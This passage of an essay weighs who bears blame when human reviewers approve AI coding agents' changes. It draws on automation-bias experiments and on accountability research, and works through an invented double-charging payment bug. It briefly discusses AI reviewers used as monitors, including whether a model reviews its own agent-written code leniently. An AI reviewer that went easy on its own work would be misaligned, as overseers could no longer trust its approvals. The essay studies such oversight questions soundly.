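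Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors stories about harm involving generative AI, and 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the company that ran the system, its user and the victim. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is calculated, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Even by the lowest estimate, the company didn't always absorb all the blame first assigned to its AI.

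Blame may depend a good deal on what an account mentions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios in which either a person or an AI asked for money and the other decided on its own to get it by hacking banks. They put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. When a later experiment added the company that had developed the AI, ratings of the human user fell. An incident report that names only the reviewer could therefore draw more blame to the reviewer than one that also describes the agent and the workload, even if both are accurate.

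Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied blame in radiology, where AI already helps check scans. They asked American adults to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. More of them sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the problem than if the AI had missed it too. People might likewise blame a code reviewer more for dismissing an AI reviewer's correct warning than for missing a bug that the AI also missed.

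There seems to be no experiment on how people divide blame between a programmer and a coding agent. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model adding a division by zero to an enrolment system. The developer approves the change without reading it carefully, and a student can't enrol. Researchers could run an experiment by giving this story to two groups and changing only whether a model or a colleague wrote the faulty line.

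So far, the experiments support a modest version of Elish's prediction. People are often more lenient towards a machine when a person is also present, and evidence that the person could do little doesn't reliably make them more lenient towards that person. But the size of the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than half the scale, and most participants judged fictional cases a few paragraphs long. A manager who knows the reviewer and can look up the day's workload might judge quite differently.

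### Whether accountable people check more

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants in a simulated flight task steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid alerted them when something needed a response. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report for NASA on related experiments.

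An earlier experiment with 80 students showed that checking had much room to improve. During six events that needed a response, the aid stayed silent. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of these events on average, compared with 0.2 for students who watched the gauges without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it about four times, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. They thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when it actually did so 94% of the time, but this distrust alone did not make them check.

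In the accountability experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students accountable for their speed or steering did not improve in this way.

A company with an ownership rule makes its reviewers accountable for accuracy. If it also counts how many reviews they finish, it makes them accountable for speed. Each student in the experiment faced only one of these demands, so the results don't show which would have more effect on a reviewer who faces both.

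Accountability may affect professionals less than students. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in simulated flights with automated aids and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whichever group they were in, but this was a post hoc finding and may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's demand may add little, and the same could be true of experienced code reviewers.

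Two smaller experiments with students disagree. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in simulated combat. Those whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

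Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied a task closer to office work. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose job applicants using an AI dashboard with planted mistakes, such as high ratings for applicants who lacked an essential qualification. The researchers told one group that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They warned another group that similar systems make errors and told them to check all the relevant information. A third group got only basic instructions.

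The people who had heard about their responsibility felt more responsible than the others, but only those who had heard about errors checked more than the third group. Across the whole experiment, people who checked more also chose more of the suitable applicants.

"You merged it, you own it" resembles the instruction that failed. It tells reviewers that the decision is theirs, but not what tends to be wrong with an agent's code or where to look. A warning such as "agents often omit the check on who may open a page" might protect the shop's customers better. However, the students had nothing at stake and at most ten minutes for ten applicants. A reviewer who could lose their job may respond more strongly to a reminder of responsibility.

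This body of research is small. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins added an experiment in which 40 people played a simulation alongside an automated partner, and half of them expected an interview afterward. The two groups played differently even though no supervisor was present, which is at least relevant to code reviewers, who mostly work alone. None of these experiments involved code. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written pull requests.

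### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer for how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. The table applies the conditions they identified to the shop.

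| Accountability encourages careful thought when people | The ownership rule at the shop |
|---|---|
| Learn about it before they decide | Reviewers know the rule in advance |
| Don't know which answer their audience prefers | Reviewers know that the manager wants the feature released |
| Expect their audience to care about accuracy | The manager may care about it mainly after a failure |
| Expect questions about how they decided | The rule makes them answer for what happened |
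| Think their audience is well informed and has a good reason to ask | This depends on who runs the inquiry |

Only the first condition clearly holds. The second may be the hardest for companies to meet, since managers rarely hide that they want software released. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead professionals to emphasize information that is acceptable to the people they answer to over information that is most accurate. A reviewer who answers to an impatient manager might likewise feel pressure to approve the code.

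*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes laboratory studies in which people who had to explain their method (process accountability) searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that people held accountable for outcomes are under more stress and must get the right answer without guidance on how to reach it.

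Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply directly to workplaces. Laboratory participants usually didn't know which method their questioner would approve of, so they had to think of one they could defend. Employees often do know, and they can follow the accepted procedure even if it is bad. A reviewer who must fill in a checklist may tick every box without asking who can open the page. Wording also matters, because being told to "justify" a view may feel like an accusation, while being asked to help someone understand it may not.

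Process accountability has not always led to better judgements than outcome accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), it did so on simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on complex tasks, where the clues have to be read together. Much of code review is complex in this way. For example, whether the shop's page is safe depends on how it works with code in other files.

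*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Process accountability helped people share what they knew, and combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone. But code reviewers learn much less from outcomes than forecasters, who find out how every question turned out. Reviewers hear about a few failures, often months later, and almost never about flaws that did no visible harm.

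No experiment has compared the two kinds of accountability in code review, so their effects there can only be inferred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer who skims 40 changes a month has their name on about five failures a year, and that careful reading would catch a fifth of the bad changes. Reading everything carefully would reduce the expected number of failures to about four, while skimming and refusing half of the changes at random would reduce it to between two and three.

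If reviewers are judged only by results, refusing changes protects them better than reading the code. If refusing causes them problems, they may instead try to deflect blame by pointing to the passed tests or asking a second colleague to approve the change. Neither response makes the code safer. Reviewers are less tempted to protect themselves in these ways if careful reading catches most flaws, because they then have real control over the result.

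Reviewers always have some control over how they check a change. If the head of engineering asks what they did and accepts an honest answer, they benefit from reading carefully even when they find no problems. The laboratory studies would lead one to expect this benefit, but the answers could also become a formality.

### Rules that add a human overseer

Governments have used a similar remedy, requiring human oversight when algorithms help decide about benefits, bail or policing. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argues that the policies also create a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who operate them. Green wants agencies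 to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price are less sceptical about the overseer but equally critical of the rules. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that adding a person to an automated system doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both and may combine their weaknesses. They list nine roles such a person might have, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and answering for the decision. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want and then make sure the person can perform it.

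A merge approval tends to mix three roles: delaying a release, correcting errors, and answering for the decision. Even a ten-minute review delays the release, which gives someone else a chance to object. Correcting errors requires far more time and knowledge. To answer for the decision, the reviewer must remember, or have written down, why they approved the change. A company could get only the delay from its reviewer and wrongly assume that it had all three.

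One reply is that an imperfect overseer may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of the serious flaws prevents some leaks, and Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly doesn't mean they never help. Skitka's flight experiment offers some support, although it added an imperfect machine to a person rather than a person to a machine. The aid caused new errors, but students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

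The reply assumes that everyone else stays as careful as before. Suppose the agents' work contains 100 serious flaws, and the developers who assign the work catch 50 of them when they know that nobody else will look. The other 50 reach customers. Adding a reviewer who catches a fifth of what remains reduces that to 40. But if the developers relax and catch only 30, the reviewer catches 14 of the remaining 70, and 56 reach customers, which is more than with no reviewer.

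Nobody has measured whether developers who assign work to agents relax in this way. Kupfer and colleagues mention a flight simulation in which two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a second person doesn't always help. Reliance may also grow with experience. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research that linked AI systems that gave direct answers to greater reliance over time, with people then missing even obvious errors.

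If developers do stay careful, the company has a good reason to keep its reviewer. But that doesn't justify holding the reviewer responsible for every flaw, because a company that knows its reviewers can catch only one flaw in five has decided to release the other four.

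## Ways to divide responsibility, compared on one failed merge

The same flaw can reach customers after a careful review, a hurried one or none at all, and the reviewer's share of the responsibility differs in each case. Suppose the online shop's next failure involves payments. When a customer pays, the shop's program sends a payment company a request to charge the card, and resends it if no reply arrives within ten seconds. Sometimes the payment company has already charged the card and only its reply was lost. To prevent a second charge, every attempt at the same payment carries the same key, a long random number, and the payment company never charges twice for the same key.

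A developer asks an agent to make these retries more reliable. The agent moves the line that creates the key into the code that repeats, so each attempt gets a new key and looks like a new purchase. The tests pass because their stand-in for the payment company either charges the card and confirms it, or fails without charging anything. They don't cover a charge that goes through without a reply. On the day of the release, 100 of the shop's 20,000 payments get no reply in time, and in 60 of those the first charge has gone through. Sixty customers pay twice, and at $50 an order the shop owes them $3,000.

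Unlike the missing check on the address page, this mistake is visible in the diff, where one line has moved. A reviewer who knows about payments and reads that line closely has a good chance of noticing it.

### Four tests for blaming the reviewer

Whether the reviewer deserves blame for the double charges depends on four questions:

1. Could they have found the defect in the time they had?
2. Could they have refused to approve the change without a penalty?
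3. Did they know the limits of what they were shown, such as tests that never simulate a lost reply?
4. Did they choose the arrangement, including how many changes they review in a day?

A "no" to either of the first two questions usually clears the reviewer of blame for the defect itself. The third can reveal a separate fault. A reviewer who knew about the gap in the tests and approved without mentioning it let colleagues rely on an incomplete check, even if the defect was too well hidden to find. The fourth can restore blame that the first two removed. A team lead who takes on ten reviews a day to look productive can't later use lack of time as an excuse, because the team lead could have changed the schedule. This follows from Davies's law that people are accountable to the extent that they can change a decision.

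The tests concern only blame. The shop can decide in advance who must explain a failure and who must repair it, and the answer hardly depends on how busy the reviewer was. In the table, the platform team runs the shop's software tests, merge rules and release tools, and the vendor sells the agent.

| Party | Has to explain | Has to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking developer | What they asked for, and what they checked before requesting a review | The retry code |
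| Reviewer | What they read, what they skipped and why they approved | Nothing, beyond checking the corrected code |
| Manager | How much time the reviewer had, and what happens to people who refuse | The workload |
| Platform team | Why the tests never lose a reply, and why the change reached every customer at once | The tests and the release process |
| Vendor | Whether its agent is known to make this mistake | The agent, plus whatever its contract promises |

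The shop refunds the customers because it has their money. The reviewer has little to repair because the developer knows the feature better and the platform team controls the tests.

The platform team's share of the responsibility is easy to overlook. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, recommends releasing changes in stages and making them quick to undo, because engineers understand less and less of the code they run. If the shop had first released the new retries to 5% of its customers, about three people would have paid twice that day instead of sixty.

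### An hour for sixty lines

In the easiest case for the ownership rule, the change is 60 lines long. The reviewer has worked on payments before, has an hour to review it, and can send it back without anyone minding. The shop later gives the same diff to ten similar reviewers who haven't heard about the failure, and eight of them spot the moved line within an hour.

The reviewer could therefore have found the defect and refused the change. They could also have opened the stand-in's code and seen that it never loses a reply. They didn't choose the arrangement, but that hardly excuses them, because an hour is generous for reviewing 60 lines.

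How much blame the reviewer deserves depends on how they used the hour. They were negligent if they approved after four minutes, but if they read for the whole hour and still missed the line, they did what two in ten competent reviewers would do, which is hard to call a fault.

The developer who gave the agent the task deserves at least as much blame in either case. They knew what the retries were for, saw the result first and could have asked how the agent had prevented double charges. The platform team is at fault if it knew that replies sometimes got lost but left this out of the tests. The manager did nothing wrong. Neither did the vendor, unless it failed to warn customers about a mistake it knew its agent often made.

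### Ten changes in four hours

Now suppose the same 60 lines are part of a 2,000-line change called "checkout clean-up". The reviewer has four hours to review ten changes that day, or 24 minutes each, so they would have to read more than a line every second. According to the blog post *Your Code Review Process Is Optimized for the Wrong Failure Mode* (2026), reviewers find far fewer defects once a review exceeds 200 to 400 lines. The team also has a target of ten merged changes a day, and the last reviewer who held changes back got a poor appraisal.

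A defender of the ownership rule could say that 24 minutes is plenty of time to read 60 lines. The reviewer only had to know which 60 to read, and the list of changed files would have included one about payments. This is a good reply if the description mentioned payments, because a skilled reviewer would then start there. If the description was just the title and the payment file was one of forty, the reviewer would have needed luck to find the defect.

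So some of the blame moves from the reviewer to the tasking developer, who could have split the change or pointed out the risky part, as reviewers often ask contributors to do. The platform team gets slightly more blame than before for accepting changes of any size.

Most of the blame belongs to the manager, who set the target and could easily see how little time it left for each review. The manager could hardly claim to be surprised that reviewers skimmed. Even Kent Beck, one of the best-known programmers alive, admits in *Party of One for Code Review!* that he has "rubber-stamped PRs because I didn't have time to really understand them". If the manager's boss imposed the target, most of the blame belongs to the boss for the same reason.

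The reviewer doesn't deserve blame for the double charges, but may deserve some for keeping quiet. A note such as "I looked only at the checkout form" would have warned everyone that no one had checked the payments, without blocking the merge or changing the target. If notes like that also led to poor appraisals, even this criticism would be unfair.

### A change that no person approved

In the last case, the 60-line change is again on its own, and an AI product approves it. The shop lets the product approve the safest 20% of its changes, and the product ranks this one in the safest 18%. The change merges in a few minutes without a human reviewer.

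The four questions then apply best to whoever set the threshold, say the head of the platform team. That person could not have found this defect. But by looking through a week of approvals, they could have seen that the product was approving changes to payment code, and excluded those files in an afternoon. They also chose the arrangement, so they deserve more blame than anyone else, unless a manager had told them to let the product approve as much as possible.

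The tasking developer's responsibility depends on who they thought would review the change. If they expected a colleague to read it, they relied on a check that never happened. If they knew that only the product would review it, they were the last person who could notice the moved line, and should have read the change with that in mind.

The vendor may have more to explain here, because it may have sold both the agent that wrote the change and the product that approved it. It deserves blame if it advertised the product as safe for payment code. Its contract may still leave the risk with the shop, as Cursor's does.

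Setting a threshold also means accepting some failures. If the product approves 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 harms customers, the shop should expect twelve such failures a year. It should therefore set aside money for refunds and have someone ready to contact customers.

### Seven arrangements

Companies and programmers have proposed or adopted several ways to change the reviewer's role. These differ in who can change a decision and in their drawbacks.

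| Arrangement | Who can change the decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on review load | The reviewer, who can send back whatever exceeds the cap | Changes wait |
| Ownership by the tasking developer | The developer, until the merge | The developer's time, and often an independent check |
| Team or batch ownership | The team, or whoever approved the batch | Time on call, and careful vetting of each batch |
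| Review graded by risk | Whoever sets the threshold | Some harmful changes go live unread |
| Release on tests alone | Whoever decides on the release | Writing and maintaining far more tests |
| AI reviewer that can block | Whoever can override it | False alarms |
| Records of what was checked | Nobody new | Reviewers' time, and evidence that others can use in court |

### A cap on the reviewer's work

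MentorCruise's *What Changes in Code Review When AI Writes the First Draft* proposes a strict size limit for changes that touch payments, personal data or other sensitive code. For most other live code, a reviewer may return an oversized pull request unread. A 400-line limit would have forced the shop's developer to split the "checkout clean-up" into at least five changes, and a reviewer would have been much more likely to notice the one about payments.

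But five changes of 400 lines take as long to read as one of 2,000, so the shop would also need a daily limit, and any changes beyond it would have to wait. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that insisting on a human reading of every line "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity". A company might want that cap for payment code. It could also shorten the queue with an automatic check, of the kind Cate has tried to design, that a pull request must pass before a person reviews it.

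A cap becomes an accountability sink when developers split their work to fit under it. One small change might create the key in a new place, and another might add the loop around it. Each would look harmless, and every reviewer could truthfully say that they had read all of their part.

### Ownership by the developer, the team or the batch

Making the developer who gave the agent the task the owner comes close to the engineers' standard of responsible charge, provided the developer directed the work. Anthropic's Claude Code team has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, co-written with Osmani, Wang (2026) explains that the team looks for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents". The team aims to involve at most one person in each pull request, according to Human Coders News' *Comment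 l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 %* (2026). Machines do most of the reviewing, and InfoQ reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Between June and September, the team more than doubled its merged pull requests, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%. These results are encouraging, even though the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and reverts are an incomplete measure of defects. But the team builds the agent it uses, so its developers probably understand the agent's weaknesses better than most.

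The arrangement works less well if the owner can't repair what they own. An Every report on OpenAI's infrastructure engineers describes staff from non-technical departments who submit agent-written code for the company's data systems. When it breaks, they often can't help because they don't fully understand what they released. Emma Tang's platform team, whose pull requests have increased five- to tenfold in a year, then has to deal with the problem. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," she says. An ownership rule that names the original author would create an accountability sink here, because that person could neither explain nor repair the change.

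If the whole team owns the code, somebody can always repair it, but finding someone who can explain it is harder. LeadDev describes a hypothetical engineer who is paged about code that an agent wrote four months earlier and the team merged after a clean test run. The engineer has to fix the code but had no part in deciding to release it. If the members of the shop's payment team were jointly responsible for the double charges, each could reasonably assume that another had read the retry code. The team could make this less likely by naming one member each week to answer for what it merges.

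Batch ownership makes one person responsible for many similar changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for scripts that make the same fixed edit throughout its code. Someone approves the script once, and its edits then need no individual review. Meta checks each edit written by a language model separately because those edits can differ. Batch ownership therefore suits changes where one example shows what the rest will be like. It doesn't suit the shop's new retries, which were one of a kind. It could become an accountability sink if the shop approved "improvements to checkout" as a batch, because the owner would have agreed to a description that covers almost anything.

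### Review graded by risk

Half of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* require extra human review for high-risk changes, and 69% agree that reading code line by line can't keep up with agents. Meta's RADAR system approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report that it has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000.

A change by Meta's coding agent has to pass several checks. The instructions the agent followed must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. A statistical model must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if those instructions have a strong record. An AI reviewer must then be at least 80% confident and find no warning signs. The change still waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it.

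RADAR's changes were reverted a third as often as others and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR only handles changes selected for their low risk, so these rates are weak evidence about whether it reviews as well as people do. Adams and colleagues present the comparison as observational, and add that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that human review would not have prevented the incidents, and that a human approver would only have been someone to blame for them.

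The risk score can also overlook what matters to customers. *Assay* (2026), a proposal for tracking evidence about code, scores each part of a program like this:

risk = ½ × min(1, changes in the last 90 days ÷ 20) + ½ × min(1, other parts that depend on it ÷ 10)

Suppose the shop's retry code has changed four times in 90 days and three other parts depend on it. Its risk score is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.3, or 0.25. Code that formats dates, with 20 changes and ten dependents, gets the maximum score of 1, even though a wrongly formatted date wouldn't cost anyone $50. *Assay* claims only that its rules are explicit, easy to apply, and stricter as risk rises. MentorCruise's method avoids this particular mistake because it bases review requirements on what the code can affect. Payment code always needs a named senior reviewer, and an AI may comment on it but not approve it.

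Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has effectively stopped using the risk score for agent-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer. Whoever makes such a decision is responsible for it at the time, but an accountability sink could develop later. A manager might raise the threshold a little, see no incidents and raise it again, until the system is approving changes that nobody decided to leave unread. The waiting period doesn't prevent this unless it is somebody's job to look at the changes, and RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day. Meta does exclude some code altogether, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts. A similar exclusion for payments would have sent the shop's change to a person.

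### Release on tests alone

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming handbook *Clean Code*, announced that he didn't read any of the code his agents wrote. He relied instead on "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, quality measurements and mutation testing, in which a tool introduces faults into the program to check whether the tests fail. Seemann (2026) quotes him in *Releasing AI-generated software* and notes that he has since "walked back on his harness use", where the harness is the set-up around the agents. Seemann doesn't say whether Martin has gone back to reading code.

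Martin's method might have caught the shop's mistake. A mutation-testing tool could remove the key from the payment request, and every test would still pass because the stand-in never loses a reply. That would show that no test protected customers from double charges. But somebody with time and knowledge of the business has to review the changes that the tests missed and decide which ones matter.

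Seemann came to doubt his first objection, that nobody can know whether unread code is correct, because reading never caught everything either. He still worries about liability. He imagines a judge telling a programmer, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you", because the programmer signed off on the release. The ownership rule would then apply to the release instead of the merge. This could be fairer than blaming a reviewer if the person who signs off also decides which tests are enough.

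People already often respond to questions about a failure by saying that all the tests passed, and this would be more tempting if nobody were expected to read the code. The shop could avoid this by requiring whoever approves a release to list the risks the tests don't cover. That person might not have thought of a lost reply, but they would be accountable for the list.

### AI reviewers that can block a change

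OpenAI sends every engineer's pull request through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises a report in The New Stack. The AI can refuse a merge more firmly than many human reviewers, who have to worry about their appraisals. It might not have stopped the double charges, however, because a security review looks mainly for ways to attack a program.

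An earlier account by OpenAI's own staff shows why blocking is harder than commenting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a general code reviewer that deliberately misses some defects to avoid false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that is often wrong. They want the reviewer to raise a problem only if this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

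Suppose that catching the shop's defect saves $3,000, checking a warning costs $50 of someone's time, and a false alarm costs another $20 in annoyance. A comment is then worthwhile if the AI estimates at least a 2.3% chance that the defect is real. If the AI blocks the merge instead, and a false alarm delays a release at a cost of $1,000, the threshold rises to 26%. An AI reviewer that can only block merges would have to leave many useful warnings unreported, so it should also be able to comment.

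*Beyond Code Generation* asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. In late 2025, OpenAI used the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that the model reviewed its own work leniently. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully agent-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones, which the researchers took as evidence that the reviewer remained similarly effective. They also found that the reviewer missed more known problems in agent-written code when it had less time to think.

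An AI reviewer can create an accountability sink in two ways. If it finds nothing, people may stop checking the code themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues call this over-reliance "a serious risk". If it blocks a change by mistake, the engineer faces a decision that no person is responsible for. Someone therefore needs the power to override the reviewer, and should have to give a reason for doing so. Otherwise a false alarm could hold up an urgent fix to the payment code while customers keep paying twice.

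### Records of what was checked

*Assay* also proposes records that expire. If the reviewer writes, "I checked that a retry can't charge a customer twice", and the agent then changes the retry code, the record expires, and nobody can rely on it until someone checks the new version. Such a record would also help a careful reviewer prove they were careful.

Such records are still uncommon for agents' own actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers log or audit what their agents do. At two minutes each, ten review notes would take 20 minutes of the reviewer's four hours. A note doesn't give the reviewer any new power over the merge, but if the reviewer had written "I haven't checked what happens if a reply gets lost," the tasking developer and the platform team would have known exactly what to test.

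A company risks valuing the note more than the check. Auditors of a company's software controls look at samples of change requests, approvals and test results, according to *someone still has to sign it*. An agent can write a convincing note for every change in seconds, and a busy reviewer can sign it without doing the check. The head of engineering could find out whether this is happening by picking a few approved changes each month and asking the reviewer, without the note in front of them, what the code does when the payment company fails to reply.
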